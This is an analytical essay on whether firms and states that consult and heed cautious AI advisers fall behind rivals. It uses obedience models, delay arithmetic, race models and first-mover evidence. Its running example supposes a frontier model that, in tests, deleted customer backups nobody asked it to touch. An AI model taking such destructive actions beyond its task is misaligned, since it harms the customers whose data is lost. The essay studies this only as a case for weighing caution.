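# Does Stopping to Consult Cautious AI Advisers Cost Firms and States the Race?

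## The claim that competition punishes those who stop to listen

An *AI adviser* is an AI system that a person or organization asks to assess a plan before acting on it, and that can argue against the plan. Its *principal* is the person or body that makes the decision and whose instructions the AI follows, such as a chief executive, a board, or a head of government. One worry is that a principal who listens to such an adviser may fall behind a rival who acts at once, because consulting takes time and acting on an objection usually takes more. If that happens often enough, the organizations that listen will shrink or disappear, leaving their rivals to make the decisions.

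Suppose a company plans to release a new *frontier model*, an AI model at or near the highest capability of its date, on Monday. On Friday the chief executive shows the plan and the test results to an AI adviser. The adviser objects because in some tests, when the model had to tidy a customer's files, it deleted backups that nobody had asked it to touch. The engineers think a repair will take four weeks, and the nearest rival is three weeks behind.

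Those three weeks are the company's *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach the company's present position. An *objection* is an adviser's stated reason to delay, change or drop a plan. *Consultation time* runs from asking the question to having understood and discussed the answer, which here takes most of a Friday. *Heeding* the objection means delaying, changing or dropping the plan because of it, which here would take four weeks, one more than the lead. The company's *competitive penalty* is what it would lose to rivals by consulting and heeding instead of acting at once. The penalty may be smaller than the length of the delay implies, since a company that holds back a faulty model may gain in *safety reputation*, which is what buyers, staff, investors and governments believe about how carefully it works. The penalty may even be negative, if the model released on Monday would have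 wiped a large customer's records by Thursday.

### Why an obedient AI needs a principal who listens

An AI that argues is worth having because one that carries out every order is only as safe as the judgment of the person giving the orders. If the chief executive wants to release the model on Monday, a perfectly obedient system helps to do so.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned this thought into a small mathematical model. A human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. A robot (their word for any autonomous system) does not know what she wants. It sees her orders, and it either follows each one or does something else. The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage*, Δ, is the extra reward it can expect to bring her, over and above what her own order would have brought:

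$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{human's order})\right]$$

Here R measures how well an action serves what the human really wants. Whenever the robot follows her order, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. So a robot that always obeys can never do better than the human, and any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which infers what she likely wants from all her past orders and acts on its average estimate, never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. The two robots behave identically only if the human never errs. The worse her orders are, the more the best possible robot eventually gains, but the more slowly it learns, because bad orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

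These results assume that the robot has correctly identified what a human might care about, a limitation that also matters for advisers. If the robot has missed something, it disobeys more than it should, and the person it serves may be better off with one that simply obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should make real systems err on the side of obedience.

An adviser can disagree with decision-makers but leaves the decision to them. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on correcting the behavior of AI models while they run, reproduces guidance in this spirit for Claude, the AI model developed by Anthropic. Under this guidance, Claude should express disagreement through channels its principals would endorse, avoid acting against them on its own, and check with them when it is unsure what they want. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) proposes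 a more combative AI "provocateur" that, instead of writing a report, asks where its arguments are weak and whether it is worth writing at all. Sarkar is concerned with critical thinking in office work, which is far removed from catastrophe, and he concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay in favor of obedient AI, predicts that faithful and obedient systems, rather than ones that argue, will account for most AI use in the first years or decades of very capable AI, for commercial and cultural reasons. If that forecast is right, a great deal will depend on the judgment of the people giving the orders, and therefore on whether anything corrects their mistakes.

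The robot in the mathematical model can improve on a bad order by ignoring it, but an adviser can help only if the principal is willing to change the plan. A principal who always consults and never heeds the advice loses time and gains nothing. Competition matters because advice can correct bad judgment only while the principals who take it remain in a position where their decisions count.

The same model distinguishes between how often a robot departs from its orders and whether departing helps. Confusing the two would spoil much of the evidence. Likewise, an adviser's *caution* is how readily it objects, and its *accuracy* is how well its objections pick out the plans that would have gone wrong. Suppose a company has 100 plans, ten of which would fail badly. One adviser objects to 20 of them, including all ten bad ones. Another also objects to 20, but picks them at random, so on average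 it catches only two bad ones. The advisers are equally cautious, and heeding either holds up 20 plans, but heeding the first avoids five times as many failures. If a company with the random adviser loses ground to its rivals, that is a reason to find a better adviser, but only weak evidence about how much heeding good advice would set the company back.

### The argument in four premises

The closest thing to a direct statement of the worry comes from a prize-winning essay. Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, argues that reckless racing brings an actor more resources, while responsible and wise actors need time to work out how to act wisely. (Leong's own hope is for AI that improves wisdom, a technology that reckless actors would be less likely to pursue.) Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

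1. **Cost:** consulting an adviser, or heeding its objections, takes time or gives up gains.
2. **Asymmetry:** rivals do not pay the same price.
3. **Reward:** the contest rewards whoever is ahead.
4. **Displacement:** those who lose the contest lose the power to decide.

If Cost and Asymmetry hold, those who stop to listen fall behind. If Reward also holds, falling behind means losing, and if Displacement holds, the losers no longer take part in the decisions that matter. All four must hold in the same contest, so a critic needs to refute only one, though it may be a different one for drug companies than for armies.

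*Cost* looks the hardest to deny, since reading an answer takes at least a few minutes. It would be refuted if organizations that consult advisers and heed them were found to finish no later than similar organizations that don't, and to give up nothing else. That could happen if the adviser works while the engineers are busy anyway, or if it catches a fault early that would have taken longer to repair later. A list of delays would not settle the matter, because one also has to know what trouble the same project would have run into without the advice.

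*Asymmetry* fails where competitors who skip precautions are penalised too. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers of AI, give the pharmaceutical industry as an example. Drug companies compete hard to be first to market, but one that skimps on safety testing gains little because it faces rejection by the regulator, massive liability and severe damage to its reputation. They think AI development lacks these mechanisms.

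Asymmetry could also fail without a regulator, if rivals had good advisers and heeded them too. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines a world in which every government consults trustworthy AI advisers about the race to build AI that designs its own successors. If the danger is real, every government hears so, and all of them can hold back because each knows what the others have heard. Goldhaber acknowledges that advisers may merely flatter their users, that good advice may be hard to tell from bad, and that trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than clever ones. Evidence that asymmetry had failed would be rivals who stopped because of the same objection or because a regulator made them.

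On *Reward*, Grey and Segerie describe AI development as increasingly a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach a key capability gains market share, the best staff and data, and the chance to set the industry's standards. But being ahead is relative. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) compared firms to runners in a race, which the fastest wins even if all of them are loafing. The company with the faulty model can take its four weeks and still come first if its rival delays for two. *Reward* would be false for a given market if latecomers with a better product regularly took most of the customers, or if several firms shared the gains whoever arrived first.

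Much of the argument's force depends on *displacement*, which is easy to take for granted. A competitor can come second without losing the power to decide. In Alchian's account, a firm needs to make some profit to survive, but not the largest profit possible. So a company that bears a competitive penalty every year and still covers its costs stays in business and keeps making its own decisions, although its margin over actual competitors may be thin.

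Losers might also survive for other reasons. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal issue on how organizations evolve, describes models in which competition takes a very long time to separate the strong from the weak, and in which a weaker strategy that gains an early foothold is never replaced. It also describes a theory that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them even when they compete badly. Cautious organizations that fell behind but kept their money, staff and influence would count against Displacement. But a single loss might be enough to displace the loser in a war, or in a race for a technology that gives its first owner a decisive advantage.

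### Pressure and selection

When rivals are gaining on a cautious organization, one that consults AI advisers and heeds them, two things can happen. It may stop consulting or stop heeding, which we call *pressure*. Or it may keep listening and, as a result, shrink, fail or be replaced, which we call *selection against caution*.

Grey and Segerie use the term "race to the bottom" to describe competitive pressure. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected position at the others' expense, and the others cut theirs to keep up. They all stay in business, in roughly the same relative positions as before, but invest less in safety than they would like. Formal race models make this reasoning exact.

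Alchian described the opposite extreme, in which nobody changes anything. Thousands of travelers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew where the gas was. If the gas is moved to another road, a different set of travelers gets going, even though nobody has changed roads. In the same way, the typical behavior of firms in an industry can change while every firm behaves as it always did.

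In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, Hannan and Freeman proposed studying organizations in terms of competition and selection, because strong inertia makes it hard for them to adapt. *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) finds a version of this argument for states in the work of Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, who held that states that conform to successful practices tend to rise and the others tend to drop out. But the states that suffer in Waltz's theory are the ones that ignore the balance of power and act unstrategically, so selection might well favor a state with good advisers.

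The difference is easy to miss in industry totals. Suppose that five of an industry's ten companies consult AI advisers today, and that in ten years only two of ten do. Three companies may have stopped consulting them, or three that continued may have gone bankrupt and been replaced by newcomers that never did. The totals are the same in both cases, so we can only distinguish them by looking at each company's history.

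Pressure and selection also call for different responses. Under pressure, the principal still has a choice, and an agreement among the rivals could let all of them go back to listening. Under selection, the principal's resolve to listen doesn't protect the organization, so a remedy has to keep cautious organizations in the contest or, as one proposal suggests, separate deliberation from competition so that time spent thinking doesn't put an organization behind.

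In practice the two mix, mostly through imitation. Alchian observed that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, especially when nobody can tell what the right decision would be. But great uncertainty also makes it more likely that profits will go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts. Firms may then copy the haste of successful firms even though it had little to do with their success.

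Alchian used an example from the mathematician Borel to show how long luck alone can keep someone ahead. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, each with one player who has been ahead the whole time. A company that has led its market for a decade without ever stopping for advice might also owe its lead to luck. To find out, one would need to know how many equally hasty companies started alongside it and what became of them.

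## Separating the time it takes to ask from the cost of heeding the answer

An organization that consults an adviser spends the consultation time on every plan it submits, good or bad. It spends the time needed to heed an objection only on the plans that draw one it accepts. Let *t* be the consultation time, *p* the chance that the adviser objects and the principal heeds the objection, and *d* the delay that heeding causes. Then

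$$\text{expected delay per plan} = t + p \times d$$

Suppose a company's adviser answers in ten minutes, and the staff take two days to read the answer and argue about it. One plan in ten draws an objection that the company heeds, which means six weeks of repairs. Asking then takes about 2 days per plan, and heeding adds an average of 4.2 days (a tenth of 42), for a total of 6.2. If the staff read and argue for two hours instead of two days, the company saves about 1.9 days per plan, a little under a third of the total. If it learns to make the repairs in three weeks instead of six, it saves 2.1 days, which is more than it would save by eliminating the staff's two days entirely.

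Whether asking or heeding delays a company more depends on which plans it submits. Asking causes more total delay when fewer than about one plan in 21 draws an objection that the company heeds. If a company submits every trivial change, its delay will come mostly from asking, while if it submits only its most dangerous plans, the delay will come mostly from heeding. When an AI developer holds back a finished model for weeks, nearly all of the delay comes from heeding.

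Nine plans in ten lose two days and the tenth loses 44, so no plan is late by the average of 6.2 days. A company with a three-week lead loses it on one plan in ten.

Some objections take no time to address but still cost the company money, because it changes or drops the plan. If *v* is the average value given up per heeded objection, the company should add *p* × *v* to the cost of the delay, with both expressed in money. If one plan in ten loses a feature worth $2 million, the average cost is $200,000 per plan. But *v* should reflect what the plan would actually have earned, including any losses from failure, so it can be negative. Likewise, *t* and *d* should include only delay that the company would otherwise have avoided, which excludes days when the release was waiting anyway and time spent on repairs that it would have had to make later.

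### Where the time goes

In a consultation, someone assembles the facts, the model runs, people read its answer and argue about it, and somebody with authority signs off. The best measurements of these steps come from clinics and software companies. The decisions there are much smaller than whether to release a frontier model, but people make them thousands of times a day, and the records show how long they take.

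Running the model is the quickest step in consulting an AI adviser. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it. After some re-engineering at Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network that uses the tool, the model answered in under three seconds on average. AI reviews of computer code take a little longer. Programmers propose a change as a *pull request*, which others can check before someone merges it into the main program. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median wait for the first AI review of 1.2 minutes when the AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviewed it were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were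 the same product. The ten minutes assumed in the example is longer than any of these typical waits.

People take longer than the tool does. In the study by Korom and colleagues, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyze, the tool answered in three seconds, but the median visit was nearly three and a half minutes longer for clinicians who had it (16.43 minutes) than for those who did not (13.01 minutes). The gap was wider in visits where the tool ran more often. Part of the human work was gathering facts. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and one complained that it "takes much time because it requires adequate documentation."

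In a later randomized trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found a median consultation of 11 minutes both with the tool and without it. The earlier study may have found longer consultations because Penda coached clinicians during it and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, whereas the trial added no incentives. Clinicians may need the extra minutes to deal with the alerts seriously. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

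Much of the time a consultation takes is spent waiting. In the studies collected in *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care*, hospital specialists spent a median of 5 to 15 minutes working on each written question from a family doctor, but median response times ranged from one hour to 39 days. At a Canadian children's hospital, according to *The impact of electronic consultation*, specialists finished 63.2% of cases in under ten minutes, but the median first reply took 0.9 days. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* describes a Dutch service with a median wait of one working day and a longest wait of 46. An AI adviser removes the wait for a specialist, but not the wait for the person who has to read the answer.

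Waiting for sign-off can add delay after reviewers have accepted a change. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites earlier research in which between 29% and 63% of a code review's lifetime was spent waiting for someone to merge changes that had already been accepted. Merges can also happen with hardly any review. In the data used in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged pull requests from AI agents were merged within six minutes of creation, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The difference can't be attributed to review alone, because harder changes probably attract more comments and some merges are automatic.

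*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of human reading as the bottleneck. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

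The human reviewers did not get faster. For pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment, the 90th-percentile time (the time exceeded by the slowest tenth) from first commit, the first saved piece of work, to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by merging a larger share of pull requests without human review. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

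He and his colleagues measured elapsed time, not time spent reading, so a pull request that took 73 hours may have been read for only 20 minutes. They also did not measure how many defects got through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss faults that take months to surface. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and where AI wrote most of the code by the end. Still, the findings are a reason for caution about the formula, because a company can reduce *t* by dropping the human reading while its records show that it consults more than ever.

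### When to stop asking

More consultation should mean fewer mistakes, up to a point. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to find that point when evidence arrives piece by piece. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, say that a model is faulty or that it is sound. After each observation *x*, one updates the ratio

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{faulty})}{P(x_i \mid \text{sound})}$$

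which measures how much better the results so far fit a faulty model than a sound one. Testing goes on while the ratio stays between two limits and stops when it reaches either.

Suppose engineers can run one test a day. A faulty model fails the test 80% of the time and a sound one fails it 20% of the time, and before testing the model is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each failure multiplies the odds of a fault by four and each pass divides them by four, so the engineers only need to track the margin between failures and passes. If they stop at a margin of two, the odds are 16 to 1 and they will be wrong one time in 17. The table shows how long each margin takes to reach and when it is worth going that far, assuming that releasing a faulty model and holding back a sound one are equally bad.

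| Stop at a margin of | Average days of testing | Chance of a wrong decision | Worth it if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no testing) | 0 | 50% | n/a |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 3.3 days of delay |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.9% | 14 days of delay |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 44 days of delay |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.4% | 154 days of delay |

A company should stop at a margin of two if a mistake would be as bad for it as a month's delay, and go on to at least four if a mistake would be as bad as a year's delay.

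Fixing the number of tests in advance would be slower. Five tests with a majority vote give a wrong answer 5.8% of the time, about the same as stopping at a margin of two, but take five days instead of an average of 2.9. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved more generally that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

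Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the wider problem of choosing, at each stage, whether to act now or gather more information at a cost. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* minimizes the expected loss from the final decision plus *cN*, where *c* is the cost of one observation and *N* is the number taken. This suggests gathering evidence until another observation costs more than the expected loss it prevents, but the rule is only rough because observations can be worth more together than singly. In the example, a single further test at a margin of one is worth nothing, since at worst it produces a tie. But continuing to a margin of two cuts the chance of a mistake from 20% to 6%.

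The same reasoning applies to follow-up questions. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to stop asking a language model the same question once enough of its answers agree. But the calculation in the table assumes that each test brings independent evidence, and an adviser that has overlooked the backups once will probably overlook them ten times. Agreement among its answers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and another two days of argument with the same adviser may reveal less than one new test of the model.

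### Decisions too fast for advice

Sometimes it is best not to consult at all. In the table, this happens when a mistake does less harm than 3.3 days of delay. It also happens when the chance to act will have gone before any answer arrives, because waiting then forfeits the whole benefit of acting. An automated trading program may have thousandths of a second to place an order. Security software may have to cut off an infected computer before the infection spreads, and a ship's crew may have a minute or less to fire at an incoming missile. A model that takes three seconds to answer is too slow for the trading program. It might answer in time for the crew, but they would barely have time to read the answer, let alone debate it.

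These cases are real exceptions, but they are narrower than they seem. Months earlier, someone decided whether to connect the trading program to the market, how much it could lose before stopping, and who could switch it off. There is plenty of time to get advice on those decisions. If a firm spends two days consulting on rules that will govern a million trades, that is about a sixth of a second per trade, all of it before trading starts. Advice given in advance can't cover a situation that neither the adviser nor the people writing the rules foresaw.

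Advice can also come too late in decisions that take minutes. Penda first considered running its tool when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, Korom and colleagues write, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. So Penda ran the tool earlier, each time the clinician finished a section of the notes. It also chose a fast model over "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models have advantages on hard medical questions, but a better answer would have been no use if it came after the decision.

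### Blaming the clock

Some decisions really are too fast for advice, so a leader who dislikes an objection can use lack of time as a more acceptable reason for ignoring it. "There was no time" may mean that the leader had no time to ask, or that the leader asked, heard the objection and thought six weeks was too long to wait. Refusing to wait could well be the right decision, but it is a judgment about the objection, and the leader should have to defend it as one.

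People also ignore advice when asking takes almost no time. At Penda's clinics, an earlier version of the tool gave advice on 1,469 reviewed visits, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. Ignoring the advice was sometimes wise, since 7.8% of the visits involved actively harmful advice. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts thought most of their responses unjustified. These findings show that a faster adviser won't by itself make people follow its advice, though they don't show that the clinicians blamed a lack of time.

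Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved red alert could mean that the clinician never saw it, didn't read it, or read it and decided against it. At the start of their study, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began coaching, the figure fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. Evidently, clinicians hadn't considered and rejected much of the advice they neglected early on.

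To test a leader's excuse that there was no time, a record would therefore need to show when the question was sent, when the answer came back, when someone opened it, when the leader decided and when the organization acted. Someone would also need to record the deadline, who set it and why before the answer arrived, and the leader's reason for refusing before anyone knew how the plan turned out. Suppose a chief executive refuses on Friday to allow two days for reading an objection, and the release then waits nine days for a marketing campaign. Lack of time was not the reason for the refusal. Another sign that time is not the reason is that a leader regularly finds two days for advice that supports a plan but never for advice that opposes it, or has time to ask the question again in wording that favors the plan.

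Timestamps alone would not show how the time was spent. *Who Approved This?* (2026), which examines approvals of AI-written code at a financial technology startup, notes that the interval from opening a pull request to its first approval includes time when the work was not yet ready for review. The records also could not show whether the two engineers read every changed line, or whether they knew when an AI agent had prepared a request opened from a colleague's account, so the researchers had to ask them privately. A leader can likewise leave an objection open on the screen for an hour and then record that there was no time to act on it. That is harder to get away with if the leader must also record an answer to the objection itself.

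## Estimating what a delay costs in different kinds of race

How much an organization loses by stopping depends on what its rivals can do in that time. The company whose model deletes backups needs four weeks for repairs. If it is racing for the only contract in its field, it could lose that contract and, with it, all its business in the field. If it sells to thousands of businesses, it may lose a month of sales. And if a rival releases a model with the same fault in the meantime, the company may end up better off for having waited.

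| Contest | What a delay costs |
|---|---|
| Only the first to finish gets a prize | The chance that a rival finishes during the delay |
| Latecomers can still sell | Profits from the missed months, plus any customers who never come back |
| Followers learn from the leader | Possibly less than nothing, since the leader pays for the mistakes |
| A bad enough error removes the player | Any of the above, less the value of avoiding removal |

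Many contests combine different kinds of race. A company can use the same AI model to compete for customers in an open market and for a single military contract, and that model can also have a fault that could put the company out of business.

### One prize for the first to finish

Suppose a company and its rival are working toward the same goal and the loser gets nothing. In the simplest model, each has a constant chance of finishing in any month, however long it has been working. The company finishes at a rate of *o* per month and the rival at a rate of *r*, so the rival takes 1/*r* months on average. If neither stops, the company wins with probability *o*/(*o* + *r*).

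Now the company stops for *d* months. The chance that the rival hasn't finished by then is e^(−*rd*). If it hasn't, the race resumes exactly as it began, because in this model past work brings nobody closer to the end (mathematicians call such a process *memoryless*). So

$$P(\text{win after stopping}) = e^{-rd} \times \frac{o}{o+r}$$

The table gives the company's chance of winning when the two are equally fast, so that it would be 50% without a stop.

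| Average time each needs to finish | Two-week stop | Six-week stop | Three-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48% | 44% | 39% |
| 6 months | 46% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 months | 39% | 24% | 11% |

A six-week stop lowers the company's chance of winning by six percentage points in the slow race and 26 in the fast one. The company's own speed doesn't affect the proportion of its chance that it loses. Against a rival that needs 12 months on average, a six-week stop removes about 12% of the company's chance, whether that chance was 90% or 10%. Estimating the loss therefore requires estimating how soon a rival might finish, which the company probably knows much less about than its own schedule. Additional rivals increase the loss because their rates of finishing add up. Against five rivals that each need 12 months on average, the same stop removes 46% of the company's chance.

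The model's oddest assumption is that nobody makes progress, so nobody can be ahead. If the work instead has four steps, each taking three months on average, a six-week stop cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 42% for two evenly matched companies, much as before. But a company that is one step ahead starts with a 66% chance and still has 57% after the same stop. At the opposite extreme, where everyone's finishing date is certain, a company with a three-week lead can stop for two weeks and still win, but loses if it stops for four.

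The formula also assumes that the company does nothing useful while it is paused, and that the rival neither speeds up when it learns of the pause nor pauses for the same reason. It counts finishing with a faulty product as a win.

### Late sales, borrowed lessons and fatal errors

In a market that stays open to latecomers, the estimate is mostly simple arithmetic. Suppose a model earns $10 million a month until its successor replaces it. Releasing it a month late costs the company $10 million, which is about 4% of the model's earnings if the successor is two years away and half of them if it is two months away. If the successor is also delayed by a month, the company earns the same amount, only later. The estimate should also include what the company would have earned from customers who sign with a rival during the delay and stay there.

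Going second can also save money. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of the research on early entry, explains that pioneers often have to teach buyers what a new product is for and find out which technical approach works. Followers get much of this free. The review cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they duplicated 60% of them within four years. A company that loses first place because it heeded an objection can subtract any such savings from its loss, but only if it can learn from the rival that passed it, which it can't do if the rival hides its failures.

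Where an error can remove the player, speed has to be weighed against survival. Suppose that releasing the faulty model at once carries a chance *q* of a disaster that ends the company, and that repairs would eliminate this risk. In the single-prize race, acting at once wins with probability (1 − *q*) × *o*/(*o* + *r*). Stopping is better if

$$q > 1 - e^{-rd}$$

A six-week stop is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 12% against a rival that needs 12 months on average, or 53% against one that needs two months. These thresholds are high because the formula counts second place as no better than ruin. If second place is worth half as much as first and the companies are evenly matched, the thresholds fall to about 4% and 18%.

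### Why theory recommends both hurrying and waiting

Two well-known economic theories of timing seem to lead to opposite advice. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) studies two firms deciding when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Each would save money by waiting, but whichever adopts first takes profits from the other.

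Suppose a product is worth $100 million to the first company to release it if that company waits until month 12, and coming second is worth $40 million. Releasing a month earlier reduces the value of being first by $10 million, because the product is less finished. A company that expects its rival to release in month 12 does better to release in month 11, for $90 million, than to come second. Its rival, foreseeing this, prefers month 10. The undercutting stops at month 6, when being first is worth $40 million, the same as coming second, so the race has eliminated the whole $60 million advantage of going first.

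In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why waiting can be worth paying for. Their theory applies to decisions that are costly to reverse, have uncertain results and can be put off. Suppose a launch costs $100 million and will bring in either $200 million or $60 million, with equal probability. Launching now is worth $30 million on average. If a month of testing would show which result to expect, the company could launch only in the good case. Testing first would then be worth $50 million on average, $20 million more than launching now.

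The two theories differ on whether an opportunity survives a delay. In the launch example it is still there a month later, while in the release example a rival takes it. So a company has to estimate how likely it is to lose the opportunity by waiting. Even if a rival that arrived during the month of testing would take the entire market, testing is better as long as the chance of such an arrival is below 40%. That chance is 8% for a rival that needs 12 months on average, so the company should test, but it is 39% for one that needs two months, which makes testing only slightly better than not testing.

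The value of waiting also depends on how much of the decision the company can undo. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't restore backups the model has deleted. An *open-weight* model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, is harder to withdraw. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the risk of misuse from releasing dangerous models this way as persistent and irreversible.

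### How pioneers have fared

Research on first movers offers some evidence about which theory better describes real markets. Early studies suggested that entering a market first was an advantage. Many used PIMS, a database in which businesses described their own strategies and results. Golder and Tellis (1993) calculate in *Pioneer Advantage* that pioneers in these studies had an average market share of 29%. In one study of consumer goods, early followers had 17% and late entrants 12%.

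But the database included no defunct companies, and businesses reported for themselves whether they were pioneers. About 52% said they were, including some that competed directly with each other. A successful company whose predecessors have all gone bankrupt can easily believe it was first.

Golder and Tellis instead used published records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories to identify the first firm to sell each product. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10%, and they led only 11% of the categories. For example, Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. The firms that led their markets in the early growth years had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In a follow-up reported by the Los Angeles Times (1996), Tellis and Golder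 found that these early leaders rarely failed and had almost three times the pioneers' market share.

That last comparison is unfair to the pioneers because it includes them whether or not they succeeded, while the early leaders are in the sample only because they did. To know whether going first is dangerous, we would need the failure rate of everyone who went second or third. Golder and Tellis cite one such comparison, a study of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976. The first newspaper outlived the second in markets that succeeded, but the two survived equally long when the study included markets that failed.

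Researchers also disagree about which company was first. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copiers, although it pioneered plain-paper copiers. They also point out that a skilled company may be both more able to enter early and more likely to succeed whenever it enters, so its success may not be because it entered early. Samsung, for example, used its technical skill to be first with successive generations of memory chips, and paid for each generation with profits from the one before.

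Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that there is no general first-mover advantage. A pioneer can keep its lead if it has technology that rivals can't copy, secures scarce resources first, has customers who can't easily switch, or sells something that becomes more useful as more people use it. Even then, the lead may not last. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of the PIMS data in which pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and followers tended to be more profitable after that.

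In *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005), Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argue, mainly from cases, that a first mover's advantage is most likely to last where the technology and the market both change slowly, and least likely to last where both change fast. When the technology changes quickly, a newcomer can start from the next version instead of copying the old one.

None of these studies measured the effect of a four-week delay. The gaps between entrants were often years, long enough for a company to build a different product. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how later entrants overtake pioneers through a better market position or through innovation, as Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook Maxim in freeze-dried coffee. A company that uses a delay to improve its product is in a different situation from one that merely arrives late.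 The safest conclusion is that companies usually survive losing first place, at least where customers can still choose a latecomer.

### How long AI leads last

The technology and the market for AI are both changing fast, so leads should be short if Suarez and Lanzolla are right. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 tests of AI ability into an index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

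The seven-week median can mislead because it includes times when a company overtook its own model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, it passed from one company to another only nine times. The other eight times, OpenAI overtook its own model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held the lead on about 80% of days, and its last three spells at the top each lasted about six or seven months.

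The same list gives a rough idea of a company's lead over its rivals, which neither figure quite measures. A rival took 104 days to pass OpenAI's o1, 103 to pass GPT-5, 126 to pass GPT-5.2 Pro and 47 to pass GPT-5.5 Pro. A six-week stop would have used up a third of the longest of these leads and nearly all of the shortest. However, the scores have margins of error of several points, and rivals sometimes drew level long before they passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days.

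Open-weight models follow a little further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag rises to six months if an open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's to count as catching up. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. For skill in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

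These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A company deciding whether to stop needs the second figure, which is a forecast. A follower that is four months behind today might need a year to catch up if it has few chips, or a month if it can copy a published method.

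The figures support two opposite conclusions. One is that AI leads are so short that any company that stops for a month or two to heed an objection is likely to lose first place. The other is that losing first place can't matter very much, because nobody stays ahead for long and another chance to regain it will come soon.

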